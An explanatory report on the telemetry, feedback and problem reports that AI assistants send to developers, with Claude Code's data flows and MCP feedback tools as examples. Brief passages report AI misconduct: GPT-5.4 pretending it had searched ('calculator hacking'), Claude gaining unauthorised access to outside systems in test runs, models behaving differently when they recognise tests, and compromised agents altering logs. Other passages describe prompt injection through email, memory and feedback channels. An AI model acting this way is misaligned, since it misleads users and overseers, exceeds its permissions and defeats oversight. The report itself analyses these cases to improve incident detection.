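# Reports that AI systems send to their developers: permission, review, redaction and control

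## What an AI system sends, and to whom

AI systems in everyday use send information back to the companies that make them. A chatbot's developer may receive counts of how many people used a feature, crash records, a complaint that a user typed into a form, or an entire conversation. Some systems can also write a problem report themselves and offer it to the developer. Browsers and operating systems have sent crash records to their developers for decades, but a record of a session with an AI assistant also contains whatever the user gave it to work on.

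Suppose a freelance programmer is repairing a client's billing system with a coding assistant, a program in which an AI model reads files, edits them and runs commands. The assistant's file search fails, and when it retries, it gets the same error five times. The assistant's developer would want to know, since thousands of other users may be hitting the same fault. But the session that would explain the fault contains the client's source code, some of its customers' names, and possibly a database password that the assistant read. The programmer may well have signed a contract not to share any of that. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, Claude Code, the coding assistant that Anthropic makes, drafts a problem report when a tool keeps failing and sends nothing until the user tells it to.

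### The kinds of flow

In that example, most of the client's code had left the laptop before anything went wrong. It left as inference traffic, the text and files that must reach the model for it to answer. Claude Code runs on the programmer's machine but the model doesn't, so every prompt crosses the network, as Anthropic's *Data usage* explains. A user can't switch this off and still use a cloud model.

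Everything else is optional in principle. Telemetry consists of measurements that the software sends automatically about how it is running and how people use it, such as how long answers took and which commands failed. It need not include any of the user's content. An error report is the technical record sent when the program fails. It is harder to keep free of user content, because a failing program may write a file name or some of the data it was handling into the record. A feedback report is a description of a problem written by a user or a model. A transcript is the full record of a session, including prompts, answers, files read and commands run. Claude Code stores transcripts as plain text on the user's own disk for 30 days by default, whether or not anyone sends them.

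Off switches tend to cover only what the developer means by these labels, and users can be misled when they read a label more broadly. *DeepSeek Harness Keeps Uploading Your Sessions After You Turn Telemetry Off*, a programmer's blog post from November 2026, describes one such case in a coding agent from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. With telemetry set to "disabled", the program still sends a session log with every request to the model, including prompts, tool results and failed attempts, along with a list of the user's plug-ins and some facts about the device. The setting stops only one of the four uploads that are on by default, the copy of the session sent when a user rates a message. DeepSeek's command-line reference mentions that the setting doesn't affect the session log, but its user guide says the setting turns usage telemetry off "entirely", which is true only if "telemetry" is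 read narrowly. A single blog post is limited evidence, but this one quotes DeepSeek's published code at a named revision, so anyone can check it.

AI systems can also send measurements within inference traffic, where a telemetry switch would not obviously stop them. In July 2026 a security researcher who goes by Thereallo found code in Claude Code that hid a marker in the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's text. The marker reflected the computer's time zone and whether the user connected through a proxy server, and it helped Anthropic spot accounts with possible links to Chinese AI laboratories. An Anthropic engineer described it as an experiment, begun in March, to combat unauthorised resale of accounts and distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs to copy it. The company had meant to remove the marker, according to Kiến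 Thức's *Anthropic bị tố bí mật cài mã theo dõi vào Claude Code*, which drew on reporting by Ars Technica.

### Sending, storing, reading, training

When people ask whether an AI company "sees" their code, they may be asking whether the code leaves their machine, whether the company stores it, whether an employee reads it, or whether the company trains a model on it. The answer to one of these questions can be no while the answer to another is yes. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, a September 2026 analysis from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that promising business customers not to train on their data is different from not having the data.

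Zero data retention is a contract setting under which a customer's code still goes to Anthropic, but Anthropic does not keep the prompts and answers once it has returned the answer. The setting covers calls to the model, and Anthropic switches off certain features that would need stored conversations. It does not cover usage statistics from Claude Code when metrics logging is on, and Anthropic can keep content flagged by its automated safety systems for up to two years, according to its *API and data retention*. Anthropic's most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, require 30 days of retention unless the customer has a special arrangement. The company's reason is that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variants of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through.

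Data that a company stores can be stolen or obtained by court order, even if nobody intends to train on it. In the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had already erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect its zero-retention customers because it had never stored their data.

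For the models with compulsory retention, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that no employee can read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled path, for instance after an automated flag, and a log that they can't alter records each access. But as the DeepLearning.AI analysis points out, "our employees can't see it" is not the same as "our systems can't see it", because a program has to read a conversation to scan it.

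Anthropic has since begun to offer these steps separately, at no charge. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) describes an arrangement in which the logs sit in the customer's own cloud account, Anthropic's software scans them, and any flag goes to the customer's staff. Customers choose the storage, the encryption keys and the fully automated review individually, so a bank can accept automated scanning and refuse Anthropic's reviewers.

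Whether Anthropic may train on a user's data depends more on the type of account than on the content. On consumer plans, a privacy setting controls training on chats and coding sessions, and allowing it extends the retention period from 30 days to five years. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026) lists two other ways data can be used for training: a user can opt in explicitly, for example by joining a tester programme, and Anthropic can use conversations flagged for safety review to train the models its safety team relies on. On business accounts, Anthropic does not train on code or prompts unless the customer has chosen to provide them.

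Feedback on a business account falls under different data terms from the rest of the account. When someone presses thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic stores the whole related conversation for up to five years, removes the link to the user's and customer's identifiers, and may train on it. A user who meant only to grade an answer has then shared the conversation on those terms. The freelance programmer could share the client's code this way by rating a single answer.

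### Who is involved

The user is the person at the keyboard, and usually the only one who can answer a question on the screen. But the user may not own what is in the session, since employees work on their employer's files and contractors work on their clients' files.

Many people use an AI system through an operator, an organisation that deploys the system for its staff or customers and can choose the settings for all of them. Operators also collect data themselves. Claude Code can export measurements to a company's own servers through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for this purpose. Anthropic labels these exports differently from its own telemetry in the program's debug log so that administrators don't confuse the two. An operator's records may also be kept longer than the developer's. When an organisation uses Anthropic's Compliance API, an interface for inspecting staff activity, transcripts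 of sessions on staff computers are kept for six years by default, while Anthropic ordinarily keeps business data from Claude Code for 30 days.

The developer receives the system's reports, often with help from outside companies. Anthropic's error logs go to Sentry, an error-tracking service, and an earlier version of Anthropic's *Data usage* listed Statsig, another outside company, as the recipient of usage metrics. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, or through the version that Google manages, the cloud provider processes the data in Anthropic's place and applies its own retention policy.

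Makers of plug-ins and connected tools are easier to overlook, because their software runs inside the assistant and looks like part of it. A plug-in from the web-hosting company Vercel sent the full text of shell commands from Claude Code sessions, according to TechRadar's *'That felt wrong'*. Ordinary websites can also receive data. Anthropic had put each user's account email address into the model's input to stop it inventing author names in code comments. When a site asked automated visitors for a contact address, Claude Code sometimes supplied the user's. One programmer counted fifteen such disclosures across four projects between August and October 2026, some of them to US government statistics services, according to Clubic's *Claude Code a transmis les adresses mail de ses utilisateurs*. On 3 November, Anthropic (2026) added a check that asks before a web or shell command sends the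 address. Six days later it narrowed the check, which now refuses a shell command only if the command contains the address and also sets the field that identifies the caller to a website.

A session can also contain data about other people, such as the client, the client's customers, or a colleague named in the code's change history. They see no permission prompt and have no setting to change, so others decide what information about them is sent.

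### Claude Code's outgoing flows

Claude Code is a convenient example because Anthropic publishes what the program sends and how to stop it. The table is based on Anthropic's data-usage documentation as of June 2026. "Provider" means the service through which the customer reaches the model. It is either Anthropic's own Claude API or one of the "cloud providers", which are Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex, Microsoft Foundry and Claude Platform on AWS.

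| Flow | What starts it | What it carries | Default by provider | How to turn it off | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics | The program, automatically | Speed, reliability and usage patterns; no code or file paths | On with the Claude API; off with cloud providers | `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` | No period stated |
| Error logging | The program, automatically | Operational errors, sent to Sentry | On with the Claude API; off with cloud providers | `DISABLE_ERROR_REPORTING` | No period stated |
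| Satisfaction survey | The user answers "How is Claude doing this session?" | The rating only | On with every provider | `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_FEEDBACK_SURVEY`; also stops when telemetry is off | No period stated |
| Transcript request after the survey | The user selects "Yes" to a separate question | The conversation, transcripts of any subagents (helper models) and the raw session log | May follow the survey; no separate default stated | "Don't ask again", or turn off the survey | Up to 6 months |
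| `/feedback` | The user runs the command | Conversation history, including code; optionally other sessions from the same project | On with the Claude API; with cloud providers it writes a local file instead | `DISABLE_FEEDBACK_COMMAND` | 5 years |
| Hostname check | The assistant is about to fetch a web page | The site's hostname, without the path or page contents | On with every provider | `skipWebFetchPreflight: true` in settings | No period stated; the result stays cached for 5 minutes |

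The automatic reports are small, and the system sends a client's code only when a user acts. This division is sensible, but it has some gaps. Anthropic's assurance about code and file paths covers metrics but not error logs. The `/feedback` command sends the current session by default, but the user can include everything from the same project in the past 24 hours or seven days, and can also open an issue on a public GitHub page. Anthropic says that it may use these reports to improve its "products and services", without specifying whether that includes training. Anthropic can keep the same conversation for five years if the programmer sends it through `/feedback`, or for six months if the programmer sends it after the survey, and it explicitly rules out training only in the second case.

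Even when a bank reaches Claude through Amazon, Anthropic by default receives survey ratings and the hostnames of sites that the assistant is about to visit. A hostname can reveal a client's name or an unannounced product. Setting `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_NONESSENTIAL_TRAFFIC` stops every flow in the table except the hostname check, which has its own switch. If another company's platform embeds Claude Code and manages the connection to the model, metrics are on by default, even with Bedrock, Vertex and Foundry.

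Setting `DISABLE_TELEMETRY=0` turns telemetry off, although the 0 suggests that it would stay on, because the program checks only whether the variable has a value, according to Anthropic's *Environment variables*. Turning telemetry off also stops the program from fetching feature flags, the remote switches with which Anthropic activates parts of the product. Users who opt out therefore lose some features, including remote control of their sessions and Claude-drafted feedback. On 6 November 2026 Anthropic added a variable that stops the fetching of flags and leaves telemetry running, but this does not help users who want the features without the telemetry.

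## Deciding whether the developer needs the report

When the freelance programmer's file search fails five times, the developer can check other sources before it asks for a report. It can run its own tests, watch its staff use the product, read public complaints, and count failed tool calls through telemetry that contains no user content. A report from someone's session is worth having only if it adds something to these sources.

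### What only deployed use shows

Some failures are too rare to appear in testing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a model can behave safely in a small trial and then give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. They estimate how likely each test query is to trigger a chosen behaviour, then extrapolate from the riskiest queries to as many as a thousand times more traffic. But someone has to choose the behaviour first, so the method can't find faults that nobody has thought of.

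Tests also differ from real use in ways that models can often detect. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers had GPT-5.2 sort sessions into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the sessions from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so the researchers imitated real use more closely by cutting off old ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and having the unreleased model write the next reply.

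This worked fairly well overall, but it greatly underestimated "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the rate after release was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments. They also acknowledge that a million simulated conversations would probably not include a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

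Simulation reduces the need for problem reports, but it also uses users' conversations, in this case from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Public data is a partial substitute. Forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average with WildChat, a collection of chats whose users agreed to publication, compared with 1.75 with recent private conversations. That comparison covered only chat, and a coding session with hundreds of tool calls is much harder to simulate.

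Faults at Anthropic provide the most direct evidence that developers need reports. In August 2025 a routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers. It affected 0.8% of requests for one model at first and 16% in the worst hour. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), its evaluations did not capture the drop in quality that users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not sent as feedback, so the engineers couldn't examine the ones they needed.

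The second set came in spring 2026. Anthropic changed Claude Code to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug also cleared it on every later turn, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic staff. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic credits the users who ran `/feedback` or posted reproducible examples online with making the fixes possible. Anthropic wrote both accounts and benefits when users send feedback, but in both it admits to embarrassing gaps in its testing. In both cases the early reports were hard to distinguish from ordinary complaints.

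A second model may miss errors that a user would point out. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) reports an experiment in which models tried to improve 2,000 answers containing planted errors, with and without simulated user feedback. A large model fixed 95.6% with feedback and 86.3% without, and a small one fixed 77.9% and 42.7%. In the cases where the large model succeeded only with feedback, a judge model comparing its two revisions preferred the corrected one only 54.6% of the time. The results on real conversations were in the same direction, though there the automated check for a successful fix agreed poorly with human annotators. The useful feedback in these experiments was a short complaint about a single exchange, which is far less than a transcript.

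A feedback channel adds little for detecting misuse, because someone using the system to write malware won't file a report about it. The developer has to look for misuse in the inference traffic it already receives, for example through retained logs or the aggregate analysis discussed later.

### What it takes to explain an incident

Knowing that something went wrong is easier than knowing why. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a framework for tracing the causes of incidents, which it defines as events where the use of an AI agent directly or indirectly causes harm. The framework borrows from accident investigation in fields such as aviation and matches each kind of cause to the information that would reveal it.

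| Kind of cause | Example | Information that helps to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| System factors: how the developer trained and built the agent | A filter lets malicious instructions through | System prompt, documentation, change logs, logs from the software around the model |
| Contextual factors: the task, tools and information in this particular use | A web page contains hidden instructions; a tool is unavailable | The user's prompts, pages and files the agent read, tool versions, errors and state |
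| Cognitive errors: visible flaws in how the agent handled the task | The agent overlooks existing code and plans a duplicate | The model's written reasoning, its answers and its actions |

"Cognitive" here refers to observable behaviour and doesn't imply a human-like mind. Reasoning, answers and actions can also help identify the other two kinds of cause.

The user's prompts and the files the agent read are evidence only about contextual causes, and the developer already holds most of the evidence about system factors. If last week's release broke the programmer's file search, Anthropic may be able to find the fault from a version number and its own change log, without seeing any of the client's code.

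Other incidents take more information to investigate. In EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed, an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public advisories whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a genuine request or had recognized it as malicious and complied anyway. An investigator would need the logs and the model's reasoning to find out. Ezell and colleagues recommend that the report include redacted logs, the exact version and basic facts about the tools, while the developer or operator keeps complete logs for a limited period in case an investigator asks for them. For customers with zero data retention, some of those complete logs would not be available.

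Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, ask for a good deal more. Two editors combined contributions from 23 experts in universities and industry on what a report should contain when someone has compromised an agent's security. Their list includes:

- the full message history and the model's reasoning
- all data the agent read or wrote, including its memory, with the origin of anything external
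- the tools the agent could use, and those it did use
- the autonomy its design allowed, and the autonomy it exercised during the incident
- who or what delegated the task, and under whose identity the agent acted
- any messages between agents

An attacker can plant an instruction in an agent's memory long before it does any harm, and the manipulated text may be gone once the session ends. Investigators can't reconstruct that text unless something recorded it at the time.

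The list is based on expert judgement, and the study did not test whether investigators find causes more often when they have all these fields. The list also includes the agent's authentication tokens, because they help to trace who did what. Anyone who steals a report containing a working token can use that token. The experts recognise the conflict with confidentiality and distinguish the evidence a system should log from the part a report should disclose. They leave open which fields should be mandatory.

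Developers can't rely on public sources to learn about small failures. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, notes that the main incident databases record harms only once they are public. They therefore miss the subtle failures that organisations find internally, which the study considers the most useful for governance. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that a harm enters a database only if someone detects it, recognises it as an AI failure, records it and discloses it. A failed file search on a freelancer's laptop will hardly ever meet all these conditions.

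The thinness of public databases is a good reason for a developer to have its own reporting channel, but it doesn't show that the public benefits from one. Reports sent to Anthropic stay with Anthropic, and Ezell and colleagues note that developers have poor incentives to share what they find. A developer that gives this reason for collecting reports should be prepared to publish something from them.

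### What a report costs

A full report of the programmer's session would put another copy of the client's password and customers' names on the developer's servers, where someone could steal it or a court could order the developer to hand it over. The risk grows with the amount of data collected and the time the developer keeps it.

Reporting can also put people off using the system. A lawyer who suspects that a conversation might end up in a problem report may leave out awkward facts or not use the assistant at all. This effect is hard to measure because sessions that never happen leave no records. It could also skew the reports if people stop using the system for their most sensitive work first.

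Attackers can also target the reporting system itself. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an attacker who provokes an incident in a system with compulsory reporting so that the resulting report discloses confidential information. An attacker who knows what triggers a report can design an attack that doesn't trigger one, and a compromised agent may alter its own logs. Publishing only aggregate figures does not fully prevent disclosure, since an attacker can submit crafted reports and combine them with the published totals to infer a competitor's secrets.

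Some of these attacks matter less when reports go privately to one developer, because the attacker never sees the result, than when a user can turn the report into a public GitHub issue, as Claude Code allows. If the developer uses an AI agent to sort incoming reports, text planted in a session can reach that agent through the report.

### The arithmetic of reporting rates

The chance that a channel catches a rare failure depends on the number of sessions n, the probability p that a session contains the failure, and the probability r that someone reports it when it happens. Each session produces a report with probability pr. If sessions are independent, the chance that none of them does is (1 − pr)^n, which is close to e^(−npr) when pr is small. The chance of at least one report is therefore about 1 − e^(−npr).

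Take a million sessions and a failure that affects one in 100,000, so that about ten sessions fail.

| Reporting rate r | Expected reports | Chance of at least one | Sessions needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Over 99.99% | 300,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 63% | 3 million |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 18% | 15 million |
| 0.004 | 0.04 | 4% | 75 million |

One report may not be enough to prompt an investigation, because a developer receives many complaints that turn out to be unfounded. If a developer investigates only after five reports, the chance of receiving five is 97% when every failure is reported and about 0.4% when one in ten is (r = 0.1).

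Reporting rates are low in practice, though studies rarely measure r itself because they count ratings per session instead of reports per failure. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) found that users of the coding agent OpenHands rated about 5% of their interactions, and a rating may not be a complaint. *UXBench* (2026) found 65 clicks on "dislike" in 40,000 sessions with AI assistants, along with 199 complaints in the text, 187 dismissals, and more than 15,000 repeated or rephrased requests. If every one of these signals marked a failure, users clicked "dislike" for about 0.4% of failures. If only the dislikes, complaints and dismissals did, the figure is about 14%.

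Serious problems can go unreported too. Medicine has had voluntary reporting of drug reactions for decades, and *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a systematic review that put under-reporting as high as 94%. In Canada, only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, reached the national monitoring programme.

For some failures, r is close to zero at any scale. Calculator hacking occurred in about 35 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, so a million conversations would include about 350 cases. But a user who gets a plausible answer has little reason to suspect that the model never ran the search behind it. More sessions, or a feedback button that is easier to use, will therefore do little to bring in reports of such failures.

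### Why more volunteers don't make a better sample

A single report can prove that a failure exists but can't show how common it is. Even ten thousand reports can't show this if the people who send them differ from those who don't.

Suppose 80% of sessions satisfy the user, and satisfied users leave a rating 1% of the time while dissatisfied users leave one 10% of the time. A thousand sessions then yield eight positive ratings and twenty negative ones, so the system appears to satisfy 29% of its users. A million sessions yield 8,000 and 20,000, which is still 29%, so collecting more ratings makes the estimate look more certain without correcting it.

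Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, the size of a random sample that would be equally accurate. According to *Missing data as data*, it is approximately f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ², where f is the fraction of the population that responds and ρ is the correlation between responding and the thing being measured. In the example, f is 0.028 and ρ is about −0.22, which gives an effective sample size of 0.6, so the 28,000 ratings are a worse guide to overall satisfaction than one session picked at random.

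A larger survey can be less accurate than a smaller one. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands* compared two surveys from India's Covid-19 vaccination campaign with the official vaccination records. The survey with a median sample of 25,000 overestimated uptake by 37% on average, while the one with a median sample of 2,700 overestimated it by 14%.

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) simulated feedback on AI from users who were up to 30 times more likely to report one kind of experience than the other. A simple average of the ratings differed from the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical correction reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points when the analysts supplied rough knowledge of how response rates vary, but without that knowledge the error was still 22 to 33 points.

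Volunteers differ from other users in experience as well as mood. In interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026), inexperienced chatbot users often abandoned conversations that went wrong, and some hadn't known that they could give feedback. Faults that mostly trouble beginners will therefore be under-reported. But *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* found similar patterns of failure in rated and unrated sessions, which suggests that volunteers' reports can show a developer what kinds of faults occur, even if they can't show how often. A small random sample is better for measuring frequency, and the makers of the programming language Go based their case for telemetry on that point, as the discussion of permission explains.

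### A test of need

Before building a reporting channel, a developer should be able to name the decision that the report would inform, because without one it has no reason to collect the data. It should then work out the least data it needs for that decision, taking into account what it already has, and identify who would be burdened or harmed by sending it.

The developer has to decide how urgently to fix the programmer's failing file search and what to change. Urgency depends on how often the search fails, which telemetry can measure better than voluntary reports can. To find the fault, an engineer needs the tool's name and version, the error code, the operating system and the number of retries. None of this contains the client's code, so sending it does the client almost no harm, and it takes the programmer a few seconds. The developer also doesn't need every user to agree to send a report.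 If the search fails in one session in 1,000, a reporting rate of 2% still yields about 20 reports from a million sessions.

A fixed form leaves out whatever its designers didn't foresee. Claude Code's memory fault appeared only in sessions that had sat idle for more than an hour, and a form drawn up in advance might well have had no field for idle time. A transcript would have contained the clue. This is a reason to ask a second question of a few people who have already reported the fault, rather than to collect a transcript from everyone at the start. Sending a transcript puts most of the burden on the client, who gets only the same repaired tool as every other user.

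Suppose the assistant appears to have used a password it found in the client's files to enter a system unrelated to the task. When Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations, it found three similar incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic could find them because it had the records of its own tests. If it had relied instead on one volunteer per run, each with a 2% chance of reporting what happened, it would have had an 11% chance of hearing about any of the six.

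Here the developer has to decide whether to restrict the model and whom to warn, and can't wait for a pattern to emerge. It also needs much more data at minimum, because the cause may lie in the prompt, in a file the assistant read or in the model's own reasoning, but it doesn't need all of that data at once. A first notice can give the time, the software version, the kind of event and the system affected. The full log can stay with the programmer or the operator until a named investigator asks for it. Each password in the log can be replaced with a one-way fingerprint, which lets an investigator trace the password but not use it.

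The owner of the system that the assistant entered has a strong interest in the report but no say in whether the programmer sends it. The programmer may be handing over evidence of a breach of contract. The programmer's consent is therefore a weak safeguard for everyone else, and in some cases the law requires a report whatever the user prefers. Whoever decides, the log must still exist when they do. Claude Code's default of 30 days may be too short, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that even the EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may run out before anyone notices a compromise that an attacker built up slowly.

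## Choosing what starts a report: the user, the program or the model

A log is useful only if something prompts a person to look at it. When the freelance programmer's file search fails for the fifth time, the programmer could stop and describe the problem, the assistant's software could count the errors and send a record, or the model could write the report, since the five error messages are already in the text it is working from. The choice of trigger affects which failures the developer hears about and how many of the reports are false.

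### What users and programs miss

Users report few of the faults they meet, and their reports are often too vague to act on. The programmer simsong, in *How I've Solved My Agentic Identity Problem*, recalls a bug report that consisted of the words "a lot errors and issues". Many users couldn't give much more detail. Lovable lets people build apps by describing them in a chat, and most of its customers can't program. Verbeek (2026), one of its engineers, says in the talk *How Lovable self-improves every hour* that they generally don't know what caused a problem. The model, however, has often been working on the problem for several turns.

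Effort is another obstacle. Kentico, which makes software for running websites, says that most feedback on its AI tools never reaches it. A customer who wants to complain has to stop work and write up a problem that is already recorded in the agent's session.

Users can also blame the wrong program. In March 2026 a user posted a report on Anthropic's public issue tracker blaming Claude Code for repeatedly wiping their unsaved changes. The report looked thorough and included a check for running processes every tenth of a second. While programmers were still arguing about it on the forum Hacker News, the user found the real cause, which was one of their own tools running on the same machine. Some commenters guessed that Claude Code had written the report, but nobody confirmed this.

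The user is often the only one who knows that a result is not what they wanted, because an app can run without errors and still do the wrong thing.

An automatic trigger needs no effort from the user and fires every time its condition is met. But it detects only what its designers defined as an error, so it will catch a crash or a timeout but not a plausible wrong answer. In the calculator-hacking case, the browser worked correctly, so there was no error to record.

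Even when a program records a failure, the record may not explain it. Lovable's agent had a file-copying tool that failed on certain file names. The engineers checked the tool and found it working, so they could not explain the failures. The cause was the non-breaking space, which looks like an ordinary space and appears in the names of screenshots from Macs and WhatsApp.

Most false reports from programs describe errors that don't matter. Agents often send a malformed request, read the error message and get it right on the next attempt, so a program that reported every failed call would send its developer many reports of errors that the agent fixed within seconds.

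Watching for subtler signs of trouble can produce many false alarms. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) searched an agent's written reasoning for phrases such as "not working" and "going in circles". The phrases appeared in 59 of 71 failed runs but also in 131 of 290 successful ones, so more than two-thirds of the flagged runs had succeeded. A more elaborate monitor raised a false alarm on only about 7% of successful runs but caught just 42% of the failures.

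A developer can also have a second model read each conversation and ask what went wrong. Verbeek considers this noisy, because the reviewer has to answer every time, even though most conversations go fine. The model doing the work can report only when it runs into a problem.

The working model can also give engineers the steps they need to reproduce a fault. Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause of the Claude Code memory fault, partly because its engineers had trouble reproducing it. But a report from the model might not have helped, because the fault had deleted the model's earlier reasoning.

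| What starts the report | What it catches well | What it misses | Typical false reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Results the user didn't want, even when nothing failed technically | Faults the user doesn't notice or can't be bothered to report; the technical cause | Complaints that blame the wrong program |
| The program | Crashes, timeouts, repeated errors | Wrong answers; what the user was trying to do | Errors that the agent corrects on its next attempt |
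| The model | Confusing documentation, missing functions and workarounds, with their context | Its own failures, when it presents them as successes | Trivial annoyances, wrong diagnoses, invented details |

### How a model sends a report

A language model only produces text, so a model-initiated report needs software that turns a certain kind of text into a message. Many assistants connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. A service that offers tools through MCP runs an MCP server. A report through such a server takes four steps.

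1. The assistant's software gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it accepts. The reporting tool is one more entry on the list.
2. An instruction sets out when to use the tool. It can sit in the tool's description, in the general instructions that the server sends at the start of a session, or in an error message.
3. When the model judges that the instruction applies, it writes a request to use the tool and fills in the form.
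4. The assistant's software passes the request to the server, which forwards the report to its destination and returns a confirmation. The model then carries on with the task.

The user notices this only if the assistant displays its tool calls or asks before making them.

Sanity, a company whose software manages website content, has built all four steps. Johnsen reports in *How to get product feedback from agents* that more than 20,000 agents have made three million calls to Sanity's MCP server since December 2025. From telemetry, Sanity could see which calls failed but not whether an agent had got what it needed. Its new tool, `give_feedback`, has one required field, a message of up to 2,000 characters in which the agent gives its goal, what it tried and where it got stuck. The agent can also name the tool at fault, pick a category and set a severity. High severity means the problem blocked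 the agent, and medium means the agent found a workaround.

Sanity puts the instruction in all three places listed above, but its error messages suggest a report only when the error is unexpected, such as a failure of Sanity's own server. They don't suggest one when input breaks a project's rules, because agents correct that themselves. The program determines when to suggest a report and the model writes the explanation, which seems better than relying on either alone. Agents can also report confusing results or unclear documentation on their own initiative when there is no error.

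Each report goes to Sentry and from there to a Slack channel, and a copy goes to the company's data warehouse. Another AI agent sorts the reports into issues, and staff decide what to fix. In one case an agent gave clear steps for reproducing a problem with `deploy_schema`, a tool for publishing the structure of a site's content. It also correctly guessed that the problem arose because Sanity had never fully documented the format the tool expected. Similar reports followed over the next few days. Sanity then documented the format and made the tool return an error in a case that had wrongly appeared to succeed, and so would not have been in any error log.

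Reports from Letta Code, a coding agent made by Letta, start with the user instead. The instructions are in a skill, a file that an agent loads when relevant, which is reproduced on the *submitting-feedback* page of Tessl, a skills directory. The agent loads the skill when a user reports a bug in Letta Code, asks for a change to the product or asks to send feedback. It must ask before submitting anything unless the user has already told it to submit, and it should not offer just because the user is irritated with it.

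Letta also sets rules for how the agent writes the report. The first line must disclose that an agent submitted it on the user's behalf. The agent must separate what the user told it from what it observed or inferred, and if an essential detail is missing, it should ask one question rather than make the detail up. The command that sends the report adds identifiers for the agent and the conversation so that Letta's staff can find the run. A short report can therefore lead staff to a much longer record, and a user who approves the text may not realise this.

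Kentico's feedback server has a single tool, `submit_feedback`, and no way to read reports back, so a compromised agent can't use it to fetch other customers' complaints. The form has fields for the model's name, the part of the product involved, a category, a severity and up to 50,000 characters of content. Kentico asks for excerpts instead of whole transcripts, and for one topic per report. Claude then summarises the reports and removes more identifying details before staff read them. Kentico caps the number of participants because it can properly process only a limited amount of feedback.

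AgentValet, a service that manages agents' access to other online platforms, sends reports to the agent's owner. AgentValet's *Report an error from the agent to your owner* describes three cases in which an agent can send a report. If an error comes with a suggestion to report it, the agent should ask the user first. If the same call has failed three times with the same error, the agent can report it without permission but should mention it to the user. The agent can also report something surprising, such as an action that succeeded with a result that looks wrong. A report can include a severity, a short code, a one-sentence message and a reference number. The owner can use that number to open the original request in AgentValet's log, so the agent doesn't need to copy any of it into the report.

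| Tool | What starts a report | Does the user agree first? | What the agent writes | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanity's `give_feedback` | The model's judgement, with a prompt after unexpected errors | No built-in step | Up to 2,000 characters, plus optional categories | Sanity |
| Letta's skill | A user's complaint or request | Yes, unless the user asked for the report | A factual account that begins by disclosing the agent's authorship | Letta |
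| Kentico's `submit_feedback` | The model's judgement or the user's request | No built-in step; Kentico asks users to check | Up to 50,000 characters, plus categories | Kentico |
| AgentValet's `report_self_diagnostic` | An error that suggests a report, three identical failures, or a surprising result | Only for the first of these | One sentence and a reference number | The agent's owner |

These reports go to the company that runs the service, whichever company developed the model. Sanity's server, for example, can receive reports of Sanity's faults from a Claude model or a competitor's. If the problem is that the model keeps making up a function, the report still goes to Sanity, which can improve its documentation but can't retrain the model. Claude Code's own drafts, whose triggers come up later with the review step, go to Anthropic. A programmer who connects an assistant to several services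 may therefore have several reporting channels, each with its own recipient and terms, and the switches that stop Claude Code's reports to Anthropic don't affect the others.

### What companies have found in the reports

Lovable has published the most detailed results. *We Gave Our Agent a Vent Tool* (Verbeek, 2026) describes a free-text tool whose messages go straight to a Slack channel. The first message described the file-name fault, which had been in the code for months, and about twenty complaints about it arrived within an hour of the launch. Engineers made the faulty tool replace ordinary spaces with underscores, but the complaints continued, which showed them that this fix hadn't worked. The complaints stopped once they dealt with the special characters too.

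About 20% of the messages have led to a code change worth making. A second agent investigates each message and proposes a fix if it can, but roughly half of its proposals are wrong. Staff review the proposals and accept about ten a day, on a platform where users create around 200,000 projects daily. A test found no effect on cost, speed or the quality of the agent's work. The number of messages jumped when the platform had an outage, sometimes before Lovable's automatic alerts went off.

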